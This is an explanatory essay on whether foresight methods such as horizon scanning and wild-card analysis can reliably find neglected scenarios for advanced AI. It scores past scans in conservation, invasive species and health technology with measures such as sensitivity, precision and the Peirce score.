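# Can foresight methods reliably find neglected scenarios for advanced AI?

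## What counts as finding a neglected scenario

Foresight is organised work on what might happen, meant to prepare people for it and not only to predict it. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) defines it as "the systematic debate of complex futures" and states that it is not prediction. Governments, companies and research institutes use a few standard methods. In horizon scanning, analysts search systematically for early signs of developments that few people have noticed. In wild card analysis, they think up events that seem improbable but would have large effects. In scenario planning, they write out several courses that events could take and ask how an organisation would cope with each.

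*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Early measures against an emerging risk can turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared or make it too late to act. Foresight methods might help AI safety researchers direct early effort to the risks that deserve it. The Singapore Consensus lists two such methods, scenario analysis and horizon scanning, among techniques that are common in nuclear safety and other fields but not widely used in AI risk assessment.

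A method for finding neglected scenarios is tested by what happens later, and most of what people want to know about advanced AI has not happened yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI would arrive only once and has not arrived yet, so nobody can grade a forecaster on it. A good record on short, well-specified questions, such as whether a system will reach a given test score by a given year, does not guarantee a good record on long, vague ones. Scenarios are even harder to grade, because many have neither a date nor a probability.

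Foresight has a longer record in conservation, health and security than in AI, and much of the usable evidence comes from those fields. Even there, the evidence is thin. The literature review in the International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) covered 48 peer-reviewed articles and 31 other documents and found only one formal evaluation of a horizon scan. The review excluded peer-reviewed articles with fewer than 15 citations, so it may have missed a few evaluations, but probably not a large literature.

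### Forecasts, scenarios, weak signals and wild cards

A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a date, usually with a probability. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that studies when powerful AI will arrive, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. People will be able to check this forecast in January 2028, but they will learn little about the forecasters from that one check, since a probability near one half fits either outcome. A few dozen such forecasts would make a track record.

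A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, with or without a probability. The best-known AI example is the same group's *AI 2027*, from 2025, a story in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research. Readers can compare its parts with actual events, as its authors do. But a scenario can prepare people well even if no version of it happens in full, and one that comes true in outline may still leave out the detail that mattered.

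A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a possible change. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026), a foresight study that set out to collect such signals, describes them as observable now while their wider implications remain unclear. One example is Moltbook, a social network populated by more than a million AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps), which drew wide public attention in January 2026. Security researchers then found exposed databases and, as Sarma and colleagues report, "largely human-directed activity". Someone who had put Moltbook on a scanning list that month as a sign of AI agents organising among themselves might have been early or might have been fooled, and the episode alone was not enough evidence to tell which.

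A wild card is an event that people judge improbable and that would have large effects. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends on who judges it, when, and with what model. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2026 that the developer Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. In the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts, made less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

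The categories overlap in practice. The European Commission's definition of horizon scanning, which Cuhls quotes, includes both weak signals and wild cards, along with trends and persistent problems. Foresight differs from forecasting in its aim. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* describes the goal of foresight as widening the range of futures that an institution considers, and explicitly not as assigning probabilities to outcomes.

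That aim goes back to the military origins of the methods. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine *strategy+business*. Corporate planners took up the technique in the 1960s, most famously at the oil company Shell. Shell began a new long-term planning activity in 1965 that drew on Kahn's method, according to *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023). Governments later set up permanent scanning units, such as Britain's former National Horizon Scanning Centre, which gave early warning of new health technologies.

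### Three claims in one word

A neglected scenario is one that gets much less attention or preparation than its probability and stakes warrant. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", particularly those that lack adequate preparation. Showing that a scenario is neglected therefore requires separate evidence that it could happen, that it would matter, and that people are doing too little about it.

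To show that a scenario could happen, an analyst needs either a mechanism whose steps have precedents or experimental support, or a rate at which similar things have happened before. To show that it would matter, the analyst also needs an estimate of its effects, because even a detailed account of how an accident could occur doesn't establish how large its effects would be. To show that too little is being done, the analyst must count the people, money and plans already devoted to the problem, which is difficult enough to be a subject of its own.

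Calling a scenario neglected also requires a standard for how much effort is enough. Suppose the effort a scenario warrants is proportional to its probability multiplied by its stakes. If experts' probability estimates range from 1% to 10%, the warranted effort varies tenfold. Two people who agree on how much is currently spent can therefore disagree about whether the scenario is neglected.

Obscurity is a poor substitute for this evidence. The International Science Council quotes one definition of horizon scanning as a search for threats and opportunities "that are currently poorly recognized". A scan can meet this definition by finding things that are obscure because they don't merit attention. It is at least as easy to assume wrongly that a famous scenario is not neglected, when it may be the subject of films and newspaper columns but no ministry has a plan for it. Improbability is no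 better a guide. Sarma and colleagues argue that a conflict over Taiwan requires comprehensive planning even if people see its likelihood as low. Where defence planners have done that planning, the scenario is not neglected, even though it is improbable and grave.

Their own study describes the conditions for a long stagnation in AI as plausible, listing a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash among the possible causes. It also notes that stagnation would substantially alter the strategic landscape, but it doesn't develop the scenario. The study therefore addresses plausibility and stakes, but one study's decision to focus on something else cannot show that stagnation is neglected. Economists may already have studied it thoroughly, and only a search across the whole field could establish that they have not.

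### Scoring a list

An invented example illustrates the basic measures for checking a list of scenarios after enough time has passed. A foresight team lists 20 of 100 candidate events. Ten of the 100 later happen, including 6 from the team's list.

| | Happened | Did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not on the list | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose a team lists 20 of 100 candidate events, and 10 of the 100 later happen or prove important, including 6 on the list. Sensitivity is the share of important events that the method listed beforehand, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of listed events that later happened or proved important, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The base rate is the share of all candidates, listed or not, that happen, here 10 of 100, or 10%. A team that picked 20 events at random would expect to get 2 right, so this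 team found three times as many as expected by chance.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on how much preparation costs and how much it saves. Acting on the whole list means paying for 20 preparations, of which 6 prove useful, so it is worthwhile if a useful preparation saves more than about 3.3 times the cost of an average one. A cheap contingency plan against a catastrophe easily meets that threshold, but a moratorium on a whole industry may not.

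### Grades of anticipation

The table counts every listed event as a hit, which is too crude for real cases. Suppose thieves use a contractor's account to copy a leading AI model from a developer's servers. If no earlier foresight document mentions model theft, the event was absent. If "model theft" appears as one line in a list of forty risks, the event was named. If a document explained how thieves could use contractors' accounts to reach the servers, the event was described with the relevant mechanism. If the developer restricted those accounts after reading the document, the event was acted on, even if the restrictions failed.

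The requirement to identify "the mechanism that mattered" has to be demanding. In this case, a vivid scenario about a disloyal employee carrying the model out of the building would earn only the grade "named", because someone who prepared for it would have searched bags at the door, which would not have addressed the actual mechanism.

The choice of grade changes the score. If 4 of the 6 hits in the invented example were one-line mentions and 2 had the right mechanism, sensitivity is 60% when any mention counts but only 20% when the mechanism must be right. People who argue about whether experts "saw it coming" are often applying different grades to the same documents. The grade also doesn't measure how likely forecasters thought a scenario was. *AI 2027* described AI speeding up AI research, but later models from the same team gave a low chance of that happening as fast as in the scenario.

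### What "reliably" adds

Anyone who claims that foresight finds neglected scenarios has to count its misses and false alarms as well as its hits, because a list of successful predictions is easy to compile. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), the futurist Andy Hines describes a predictor who complains that nobody listened to one correct call but doesn't mention the dozens of other predictions that came to nothing. Hines also admits that when clients ask futurists for their track record, the first response is often to steer the conversation away from accuracy, on the grounds that forecasts are tools for stimulating thought. That is a fair defence of foresight as an exercise for participants, but it doesn't support the claim that foresight finds neglected scenarios.

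The percentage of correct predictions is also an inadequate measure, as meteorologists learned in 1884. Ebert and Milne (2022) describe the case in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 predictions of whether tornadoes would occur, and more than 96% were correct. Critics soon pointed out that someone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%, because there were only 51 tornadoes. Likewise, the invented list sorted 82 of the 100 events correctly, but an empty list would have sorted 90 correctly. Someone who dismisses every alarming AI scenario can also build up an excellent record until one of those scenarios happens.

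Finley did have skill, though. Of his 100 tornado warnings, 28 came true, about 15 times as many as expected by chance. Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only skill score in the literature that suits rare and severe events. It is sensitivity minus the share of non-events that the forecaster wrongly warned about. The invented list scores 6/10 − 14/90, or about 0.44. A list of all 100 candidates scores 1 − 1 = 0 despite its perfect sensitivity, and an empty list also scores 0.

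Scanning units can be audited this way. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, compared the National Horizon Scanning Centre's predictions with experts' opinion of each technology's impact three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter (its sensitivity), and 14% of those it flagged mattered (its precision). It had also correctly passed over 73% of the technologies that turned out not to matter. These figures imply a base rate of about 6%, so a technology the centre flagged was more than twice as likely to matter as one picked at random. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 36% to 92%, because very few of the technologies were important.

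Finley and the centre both had a fixed set of candidates, which AI scenarios lack. Finley could count the occasions when no tornado came, but nobody can count the AI scenarios that no one wrote down and that did not happen. Without that count, there is no base rate. Ebert and Milne note that some measures do not need it, but that using them makes the question of whether a performance beats chance doubtful at best and impossible to answer at worst. A study of AI scenarios therefore has to fix its candidates in advance or settle for weaker conclusions.

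Warnings can also change what they warn about. Simpson and colleagues caution that an early warning system may reduce a technology's impact, since the system's main purpose is to help control the technology's adoption. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that AGI forecasts attract money and talent and signal urgency to regulators, and so may bring AGI sooner. If a scenario leads somebody to prevent the event, the scenario is counted in the table as a false alarm, along with scenarios that were never going to happen. To tell the two apart, a scorer has to trace what people did after the warning.

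## Horizon scanning and how often its lists prove right

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, started an annual horizon scan because his field had missed the environmental costs of biofuels. President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed these costs, which became apparent only much later. They think the field could have foreseen them if anyone had been looking. The first scan took place in 2009, and other groups have since adapted the procedure to invasive species, Antarctic research and biological engineering.

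### From 96 issues to 15

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth round in enough detail to follow an issue from start to finish. They use a modified Delphi technique, in which experts score items privately, discuss them as a group and then score them privately again.

The 2026 panel had 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five issues, ideally novel and largely unknown, that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. Panellists drew on their own research and consulted an estimated 700 people by email, on social media and in conversation. They submitted 96 issues in total. The organisers removed six about shifts in geopolitical funding, which they considered out of scope, and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, leaving 88.

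Each panellist then scored the issues alone and in confidence, from 1 to 1,000, for novelty and potential impact together. Scoring 88 items is tiring, so the organisers sent out three versions of the list in different orders. They converted the scores to ranks so that panellists who scored generously would not have more influence. Before the workshop they merged another pair of issues and replaced two more, one because it raised ethical concerns and one because an earlier scan had covered it. They also judged three issues too well known because more than 55% of participants had heard of each. Panellists could argue for keeping a well-known or low-ranked issue, and they kept one this way, which brought the shortlist to 35.

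Before the workshop in September 2025, each panellist looked into four or five issues that other people had submitted. At the workshop, the panel debated each shortlisted issue, and panellists scored it again privately as soon as its discussion ended. The 15 issues with the highest median ranks became the published list. One concerns the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave behind, typically 5 to 20 kilometres per drone. Another is the effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on demand for farmland.

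Some rounds have had further safeguards against persuasive colleagues. In the fifth round, the person who had suggested an issue could not be among the first three to discuss it (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*). In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) kept the proposers' names secret and gave each issue two anonymous "cynics" to criticise it.

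### Where a neglected issue drops out

The panel cannot score an issue that nobody in its network has noticed. The organisers say only that more than 10% of the 700 people consulted for the 2026 scan came from countries outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Sutherland and Ockendon also admit that they have struggled to find people who understand new technologies well. In *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, Sigmund, Barra and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers favour subjects that are easy to fund and publish, so the problems of poorer countries continue to get little attention. One of their examples is a large steel plant that discharged cyanide, where local fishermen were the first to notice the dead fish.

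The novelty rules remove a different set of issues. The 55% rule is based only on whether panellists have heard of an issue, so it can exclude a well-known issue that nobody has planned for. The organisers left out the funding cuts on similar grounds, because they were already happening and widely discussed. Dropping an issue because an earlier scan covered it is reasonable only if somebody has acted on it since. Without such rules, the same few large problems might fill the list every year. But they favour obscure issues, and the panel doesn't separately measure how much anyone is doing about an issue.

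Panellists eliminated more than half of the 88 issues in the first scoring, before any discussion. In the 2014 round, they worked at this stage from descriptions of about 200 words. A specialist may see at once why an obscure development matters, but the rest of the panel, who work in other fields, have to see it from a short description.

The final scoring also works against minority views. Suppose 12 of 26 panellists rank an issue first out of 35 and the other 14 rank it thirtieth. Its median rank is 30, so it misses the list, although its mean rank would be below 17, close to the cut. The organisers switched from means to medians to reduce bias. Medians stop a few enthusiasts from forcing a pet topic onto the list, but they also keep off issues that only a few panellists correctly rank highly.

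The need to publish can also push horizon scans toward familiar issues. Hulme (2024), in *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of foresight methods in the study of biological invasions, points out that academic journals expect authors to support their findings with published evidence. An issue with enough published evidence may no longer be a weak signal. Hulme found that most of the "emerging" issues in that field's horizon scans were already well known to researchers.

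### What automated scanning changes

Software can search far more widely than 700 people can. Since 2017 the European Food Safety Authority has run a system that searches over 12,000 sources in 72 languages for mentions of more than 1,000 plant pests. Full-time analysts still have to process what it retrieves. Hulme judges that automated systems can be poor at detecting weak signals because they generate so much noise. Two Australian systems that scanned the internet for biosecurity threats became obsolete because they were expensive and seldom succeeded. PREDICT, an American programme that combined internet surveillance with sampling of wild animals, was supposed to give early warning of animal viruses that could infect people. It failed to do so and closed after a decade, a few months before Covid-19 emerged.

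Both people and software can be too slow to spot a threat. A panel of experts rated the red imported fire ant a high risk to Europe, but the ant was already established in Sicily by the time they published. The food safety authority's plant-health scan reported the ant's arrival only after the media had, far too late for an effective eradication campaign.

Sigmund and colleagues suggest scanning local news in every language, using AI models to translate it. This could find problems that never reach a scientific journal. Language models can also sort search results, so the complaint about noise may soon be out of date. Seymour and colleagues argue for keeping human experts because they know things that are not yet online and can recognise an issue that has no established keywords. The second reason is weaker now that software can search by meaning. The first still holds, and it matters for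 information that companies or governments keep private.

A wider search also leaves more to discard, because the panel still has to choose 15 issues. Every filter described above still applies. In a small example of what may follow, the 2026 conservation scan's organisers discovered while preparing for the workshop that somebody had used generative AI to write two of the issues. Both reached the workshop, where the panel examined them more strictly than the rest, and neither made the final list. Because of that stricter scrutiny, their rejection is weak evidence about the quality of AI-generated ideas.

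### The 2009 conservation list, ten years later

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) followed the first scan's 15 topics through a decade of scientific literature and news coverage. Five appeared to have had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental uses of mobile sensors. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

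The scan's precision is therefore 33% if only widespread effects count and 73% if moderate ones count too. Either figure is respectable for a list of issues that were supposed to be poorly known in 2009. Sutherland and Ockendon make a stronger claim in their own summary, that almost all the issues have increased in importance, but this is a looser standard than having an effect.

The review has three weaknesses. Several of the reviewers had also run the scan. They measured a topic's development partly by how much people wrote about it, which reflects attention rather than effect. Most importantly, they traced only the topics on the list. Nobody counted the issues that became important between 2009 and 2019 without appearing on it, so the share of important issues that the scan caught is unknown.

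In the 2026 paper, Sutherland and colleagues also give a shorter review of six issues from the 2016 scan, including artificial superintelligence, which they say "has undergone a rapid development". Their evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process sound recordings and draw maps, and that funds may shift towards large organisations able to do research remotely. These are real effects of AI, but they don't require superintelligence. On the scale of anticipation set out earlier, the 2016 scan named AI but didn't describe the mechanism that mattered.

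Another of the six was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which melting ice was opening to fishing fleets. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 has ruled out unregulated fishing there for at least 16 years. This would be a false alarm in a simple count, but Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), a news report on the scan, describes it as a fear that was partially averted. The scanners say they cannot determine whether listing an issue changed what happened to it.

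### Britain's invasive species

Some horizon scans list species, which are easier to count than issues. *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 exercise to list the non-native animals and plants most likely to reach Britain within ten years, establish themselves and harm native wildlife. Working in five groups, 28 British specialists considered 591 species. They scored each from 1 to 5 for likelihood of arrival, of establishment and of impact, and multiplied the three scores, for a maximum of 125. They took 245 species to a two-day workshop and agreed on a list of 93, with the top 30 ranked in bands. The quagga mussel, a freshwater shellfish from the region of the Black and Caspian Seas, had the maximum score and came first by unanimous vote. It was found in Britain five months after the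 list came out.

*Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2026) checked the list after ten years. It counted 92 species because the original paper had named one fewer than it announced, and found that 31 had arrived, a precision of 34%. The ranking was informative at the top, where 9 of the first 10 species had arrived. Further down it made little difference, as 3 of 10 had arrived in the second band, 4 of 10 in the third, and about a quarter of the remaining 62.

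Peyton and colleagues also looked for arrivals the experts had not listed, and found 112 in the national database. The list had therefore included 31 of the 143 species that arrived, or 22%.

That figure understates the experts' performance, because they were listing only harmful species and many of the 112 unlisted arrivals are probably harmless. In a quick preliminary review, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 of the 112 may do harm and that another 22 are uncertain. Sensitivity is 56% (31 of 55) if only the 24 count as misses, and 40% (31 of 77) if the uncertain species count too. On this estimate, the experts listed roughly half of the harmful arrivals. It assumes that all 31 listed arrivals are harmful, although only nine had established lasting populations.

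The list's advantage over chance is harder to establish because Peyton and colleagues do not say how many of the 112 were among the 591 species that the experts considered and rejected. If none were, the base rate among the candidates was 31 out of 591, or 5%, and a listed species was more than six times as likely to arrive as an average candidate. If all were, the base rate was 24%, and a listed species was only 1.4 times as likely.

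The paper gives four possible reasons for missing a species: there was no information on its impacts, there was none on its routes into the country, nobody knew that people were trading it, or the panel lacked an expert on that group of organisms. Roy, Rorke and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they repeated the exercise in *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*. They mention that the blood cockle arrived without having been on any earlier list, and call for a critical review of such omissions.

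Arrivals can also be hard to record. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified the first evidence, a photograph of one killed by a cat, until 2022. Peyton and colleagues also count a lionfish sighting as a hit, although nobody caught the fish and it may not have been the lionfish species on the 2013 list.

### Health technologies, and why most alarms were false

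The National Horizon Scanning Centre, whose predictions Simpson and colleagues checked, is the one case here with a full set of accuracy figures: a sensitivity of 71%, a precision of 14% and a specificity (the share of unimportant technologies correctly passed over) of 73%. It may seem odd that a unit which was right more than 70% of the time about both important and unimportant technologies should also have been wrong in six of every seven alarms. The explanation is the base rate, which Bayes' rule recovers from the other figures:

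odds that a flagged technology matters = odds that any technology matters × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The last part, 0.71 ÷ 0.27, is about 2.6, so a flag from the centre multiplied the odds by about 2.6. A precision of 14% corresponds to odds of 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or 0.163. Dividing 0.163 by 2.6 gives starting odds of 0.062, a probability of about 6%. Applied to 1,000 technologies, these rates give the following numbers.

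| | Mattered | Did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 43 | 254 | 297 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 686 | 703 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The centre wrongly flagged only 27% of the unimportant technologies, but there were so many of these that the false alarms far outnumbered the 43 hits. For even half its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, it would have needed a specificity of about 95%. The share of correct alarms falls further when events are rarer. If 1% of technologies had mattered instead of 6%, fewer than 3% of its alarms would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

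The centre also reports that 98% of the technologies it did not flag turned out not to matter. The table shows that 94% of all the technologies did not matter, so this figure would have been high even if the centre had flagged technologies at random.

These estimates are uncertain. If the true sensitivity was 36%, the lower end of its confidence interval, a flag would have raised the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Simpson and colleagues also warn that they judged accuracy against expert opinion, an imperfect standard that may have biased the results.

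*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how many of the technologies found by scanning later had full assessment reports. RedETS, a Spanish programme for assessing health technologies, scans for new devices, tests and procedures, but not drugs. Its scanners identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023, mostly from the research database PubMed, the biomedical press and industry. In a preliminary analysis of the technologies from these main sources, 31% later had full assessment reports, and the scanners had identified all of those three years before the assessment.

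Three years is a useful lead time, and much longer than the quagga mussel's five months. But a full assessment shows only that officials thought a technology was worth studying, not that it changed medical care. Being on the scanners' list may also have helped a technology get assessed. The evaluation does not report how many assessed technologies the scanners had missed.

### Objections to the hit rates

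Invasion biologists Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* that governments have made horizon scanning a flagship policy tool despite limited evidence of its net effectiveness.

One of Haubrock and colleagues' objections is detection bias. Once a species is on a list, inspectors and volunteers watch for it, so they find it more often than an equally common unlisted species. Suppose people recorded 90% of the listed species that reached Britain but only 60% of the unlisted ones. Then about 34 listed and 187 unlisted species would have arrived, and the listed share of arrivals would be 16% rather than 22%. Nobody knows the real detection rates. Peyton and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and tried to limit it by having the same specialists judge the species in both periods where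 possible, but that does not correct for how hard other people had looked. Haubrock and colleagues accept that it makes sense to direct surveillance at high-risk species, but they object to treating the extra detections as proof that a scan reduces risk.

They also object that the predictions are circular, because experts tend to list species already known to be invasive elsewhere. The British data support this. Of the 31 listed species that arrived, 19 had turned up in Britain before without establishing themselves, and all but one, the brown marmorated stink bug, had earlier records from Britain or nearby European countries. The 2025 scan lists only species with a documented history of invasion elsewhere. According to figures that Hulme cites, more than half of the alien species recorded worldwide since 1950 had no earlier record of establishment in another region, so a list with that condition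 cannot include them.

For this reason Hulme calls such lists environmental scans, which search existing data for near-term threats. He reserves "horizon scan" for a search for issues at the margins of current thinking. A neglected AI scenario is much more like an issue at the margins than like a near-term threat such as a mussel that has already spread through the Netherlands. The British test has the best data of any evaluation described here, but it measured success at an easier task than finding neglected scenarios.

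Even a correct prediction of arrival does not show that anyone avoided harm. Haubrock and colleagues want evaluators to compare outcomes with and without a scan, using measures such as response times, successful eradications and avoided damage. They concede that this is difficult because few programmes monitor invasions for long enough. They add that spending money on ranking threats reduces harm only if somebody also pays for border controls and rapid response. Hulme likewise finds little evidence that decision-makers follow up on academics' lists.

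### The scanners' reply

Sutherland and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a horizon scan should include an unlikely issue if its effects could be substantial. By that standard, a list has not failed if few of its issues come true, as long as preparing for them takes few resources. They also argued that scanning may be most valuable when it prompts people to prevent a threat. Their example was sterile farming, the practice of clearing wildlife and vegetation from around crops to keep food free of contamination. Their 2012 scan had listed it, and American regulators working on a new food safety law learned of its possible ecological effects partly from that list. The evidence for this is a personal communication, so it is suggestive at most.

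The yellow-legged hornet, a predator of honeybees and other pollinators, is a better case. The 2013 British list placed it in the top ten. The authorities then added it to their alert list, set up surveillance and asked the public to report sightings. Between 2016 and 2023 people recorded the hornet 118 times and response teams destroyed 109 nests, and it has not established itself in Britain. Haubrock and colleagues name it among widespread invaders that nobody can permanently eradicate any more. Being an island helped Britain, and since the hornet was already in western Europe before 2013, officials might have prepared for it without a list. Still, the authorities acted on the warning, and the harm has so far been small. The hornet is one hit among 31 when arrivals are counted, but it would be a false alarm if only established species counted.

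Prevention may also explain why some other species did not arrive. After the EU banned sales of the American bullfrog, British experts lowered its score for likelihood of arrival.

Finally, scanning is cheap. The conservation scan has an annual budget of £9,000, according to Sutherland and Ockendon, and often spends less. That excludes experts' unpaid time. The organisers of a scan covering 13 UK Overseas Territories valued such contributions at almost £1 million. Even so, a government would recover the cost of a scan many times over if it prevented a single serious invasion. Peyton and colleagues cite an estimate that invasive species cost the British economy around £3.9 billion a year. Scanning can therefore be justified without a high hit rate if there is evidence that its lists cause useful action more often than would happen anyway. So far, that evidence consists of a few good examples.

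### What AI scenarios lack

Evaluators of the species and health scans could calculate as much as they did because of three features of their fields. The first is a fixed list of candidates, which AI scenarios lack. Everyone would count a hornet species as one candidate, but an author can split or merge AI scenarios at will. They could count "AI-enabled fraud" as one scenario or thirty, and the choice changes both precision and the base rate.

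Events also recur in these fields. At least 143 non-native species reached Britain in a decade, enough to show that the top of the ranking was more reliable than the rest. A scan limited to AI harms that recur, such as fraud with cloned voices, could build a similar record, whereas a permanent loss of human control over an AI system could happen only once.

Outcomes are also easier to judge for non-native species than for AI. Biologists argue about whether a species has established itself, but they can usually agree on which species it is. Conservation scientists listed artificial superintelligence as an issue and, ten years later, counted ordinary image recognition as a development of it. Anyone scoring AI scenarios will face many such decisions, and a sympathetic scorer can count a miss as a hit.

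The annual conservation scan is the closest of these exercises to a scan for AI scenarios, because its issues are open-ended and mostly one-off. It also has the thinnest record. A team that included the scan's own organisers graded 15 topics but did not count the issues the scan had missed.

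## Generating wild cards

A horizon scan can only list what somebody has already noticed. Wild cards are meant to cover events that have left little or no trace, so people have to invent them. Three research institutes introduced the idea in a 1992 study for business, and the American futurist John Petersen later extended it to whole societies. Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, reviews a standard list of 33 foresight methods and rejects wild cards as "a concept, not a method". Practitioners have no single procedure comparable to the scoring rounds of a horizon scan, but they use a few recognisable techniques.

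### Inventing the event

The most direct technique is to write down something a plan takes for granted and suppose that it is false. In a chapter of the Singaporean National Security Coordination Secretariat's *Thinking about the Future* (2008), Petersen argues that people are prisoners of their mental images of the future. If analysts never imagine a peace deal in the Middle East, he writes, every policy they propose will assume conflict. He also suggests that Mercedes-Benz "may well within two years" sell a diesel car that runs largely on water, but no such car appeared. Reversing assumptions widens the range of ideas, but it doesn't filter out the bad ones.

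Another technique is to combine trends. *Surprising Scenarios. Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight* (Hauptman and Steinmüller, 2018) describes FESTOS, a European project that looked for ways criminals and terrorists might abuse new technologies. Its experts combined internet-connected objects, materials that change shape on command and molecular-scale manufacturing to arrive at the idea of household goods that repair themselves. They then asked what would happen if a malicious signal made these goods destroy themselves instead. Twenty trends make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the hard part is deciding which combinations deserve attention.

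Organisers also ask outsiders for wild cards. For iKNOW, a European project that ran from 2008 to 2011, researchers searched science fiction books for ideas and invited the writers to workshops. Hauptman and Steinmüller report that these ideas were about as good as those from other sources. They did not measure this, but their impression gives little reason to expect better ideas from novelists. A stronger reason to consult outsiders is that they disagree with the experts. Hauptman and Steinmüller want foresight teams to keep unpopular views, which the median scores of a horizon scan tend to eliminate.

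Finally, a team can start with a catastrophe and work backwards, asking what must have gone wrong for it to happen. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), an article from an Australian security policy site, similarly recommends asking what you would regret not having done. Working backwards forces the team to describe a mechanism, so it is more likely than the other techniques to produce something planners can act on.

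### Rating the cards and watching for signs

A team then has to choose among its cards. Petersen's Arlington Impact Index scores each event on seven factors: how soon it would come, how far its effects would reach, how vulnerable people are, how uncertain the outcome is, how strongly people would oppose it, how fast it would change things and how deeply it would affect individual lives. The index leaves out the event's probability, so a team cannot use it alone to set priorities.

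The iKNOW team collected more than 1,000 wild cards and weak signals and had experts assess 60 of each in detail. The experts scored each wild card from 1 to 5 for the priority it deserved and for its impact on eight areas, such as the economy and security. They also judged how well prepared decision-makers were, so the exercise came closer to measuring neglect than the conservation scan, where panellists scored only novelty and impact. The iKNOW experts generally rated preparedness very low, even for cards they considered important. But if preparedness is low for nearly every card, the score gives little help in choosing between them.

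The usual definition of a wild card may also lead a team to search in the wrong place. Hines describes a typology by the futurist Oliver Markley that classifies wild cards by credibility as well as probability and impact. The classic type is an event that people agree is possible but unlikely. Another type is probable and serious, but few people believe in it. This type is much closer to a neglected scenario, and a team that asks only for improbable events may miss it. Hines also cites a finding by the futurist Elina Hiltunen that many supposed wild cards were gradual changes that someone could have tracked.

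The theory of how to track weak signals comes from Igor Ansoff, a founder of strategic management. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, noted that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis of the early 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems, even though commentators had blamed earlier corporate surprises on the lack of such systems. He proposed that firms match their response to how much they know. A firm with only a vague sense of threat can pay closer attention and make itself more flexible, and leave expensive action until the threat is clearer. Ansoff (1980), in *Strategic issue management*, developed this into a system for responding to signals as they arrive, in contrast to periodic planning.

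Collecting signals may be easier than interpreting them. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023) write in *Building Hyper-Awareness* that many organisations scan for weak signals but most dismiss what they find as anomalies. A wild card can help people see what an odd observation might mean. It can also mislead them, since anyone who looks for signs of a favourite scenario will find some. After the event, people reinterpret the past and the signs look obvious. A team should therefore write down the signs it expects, and the facts that would rule the card out, before it starts watching.

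### An AI example

Suppose planners at a group of banks write down the assumption that if one AI model approves a fraudulent payment, a second model from another developer will catch it. The reverse is that both models approve it. If banks are also increasingly buying their models from the same few developers, this becomes a problem for many banks at once. The wild card could then read: "Before the end of 2030, one way of disguising payment orders gets past the AI checks of at least 20 banks, which together use models from at least three developers, and the banks lose more than $1 billion within three days of the first disguised order."

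The planners' assumption depends on the models making different mistakes. If each model misses 1% of fraudulent orders and the misses are independent, both miss one fraudulent order in 10,000. If they miss the same orders, both miss one in 100, so the second check adds nothing.

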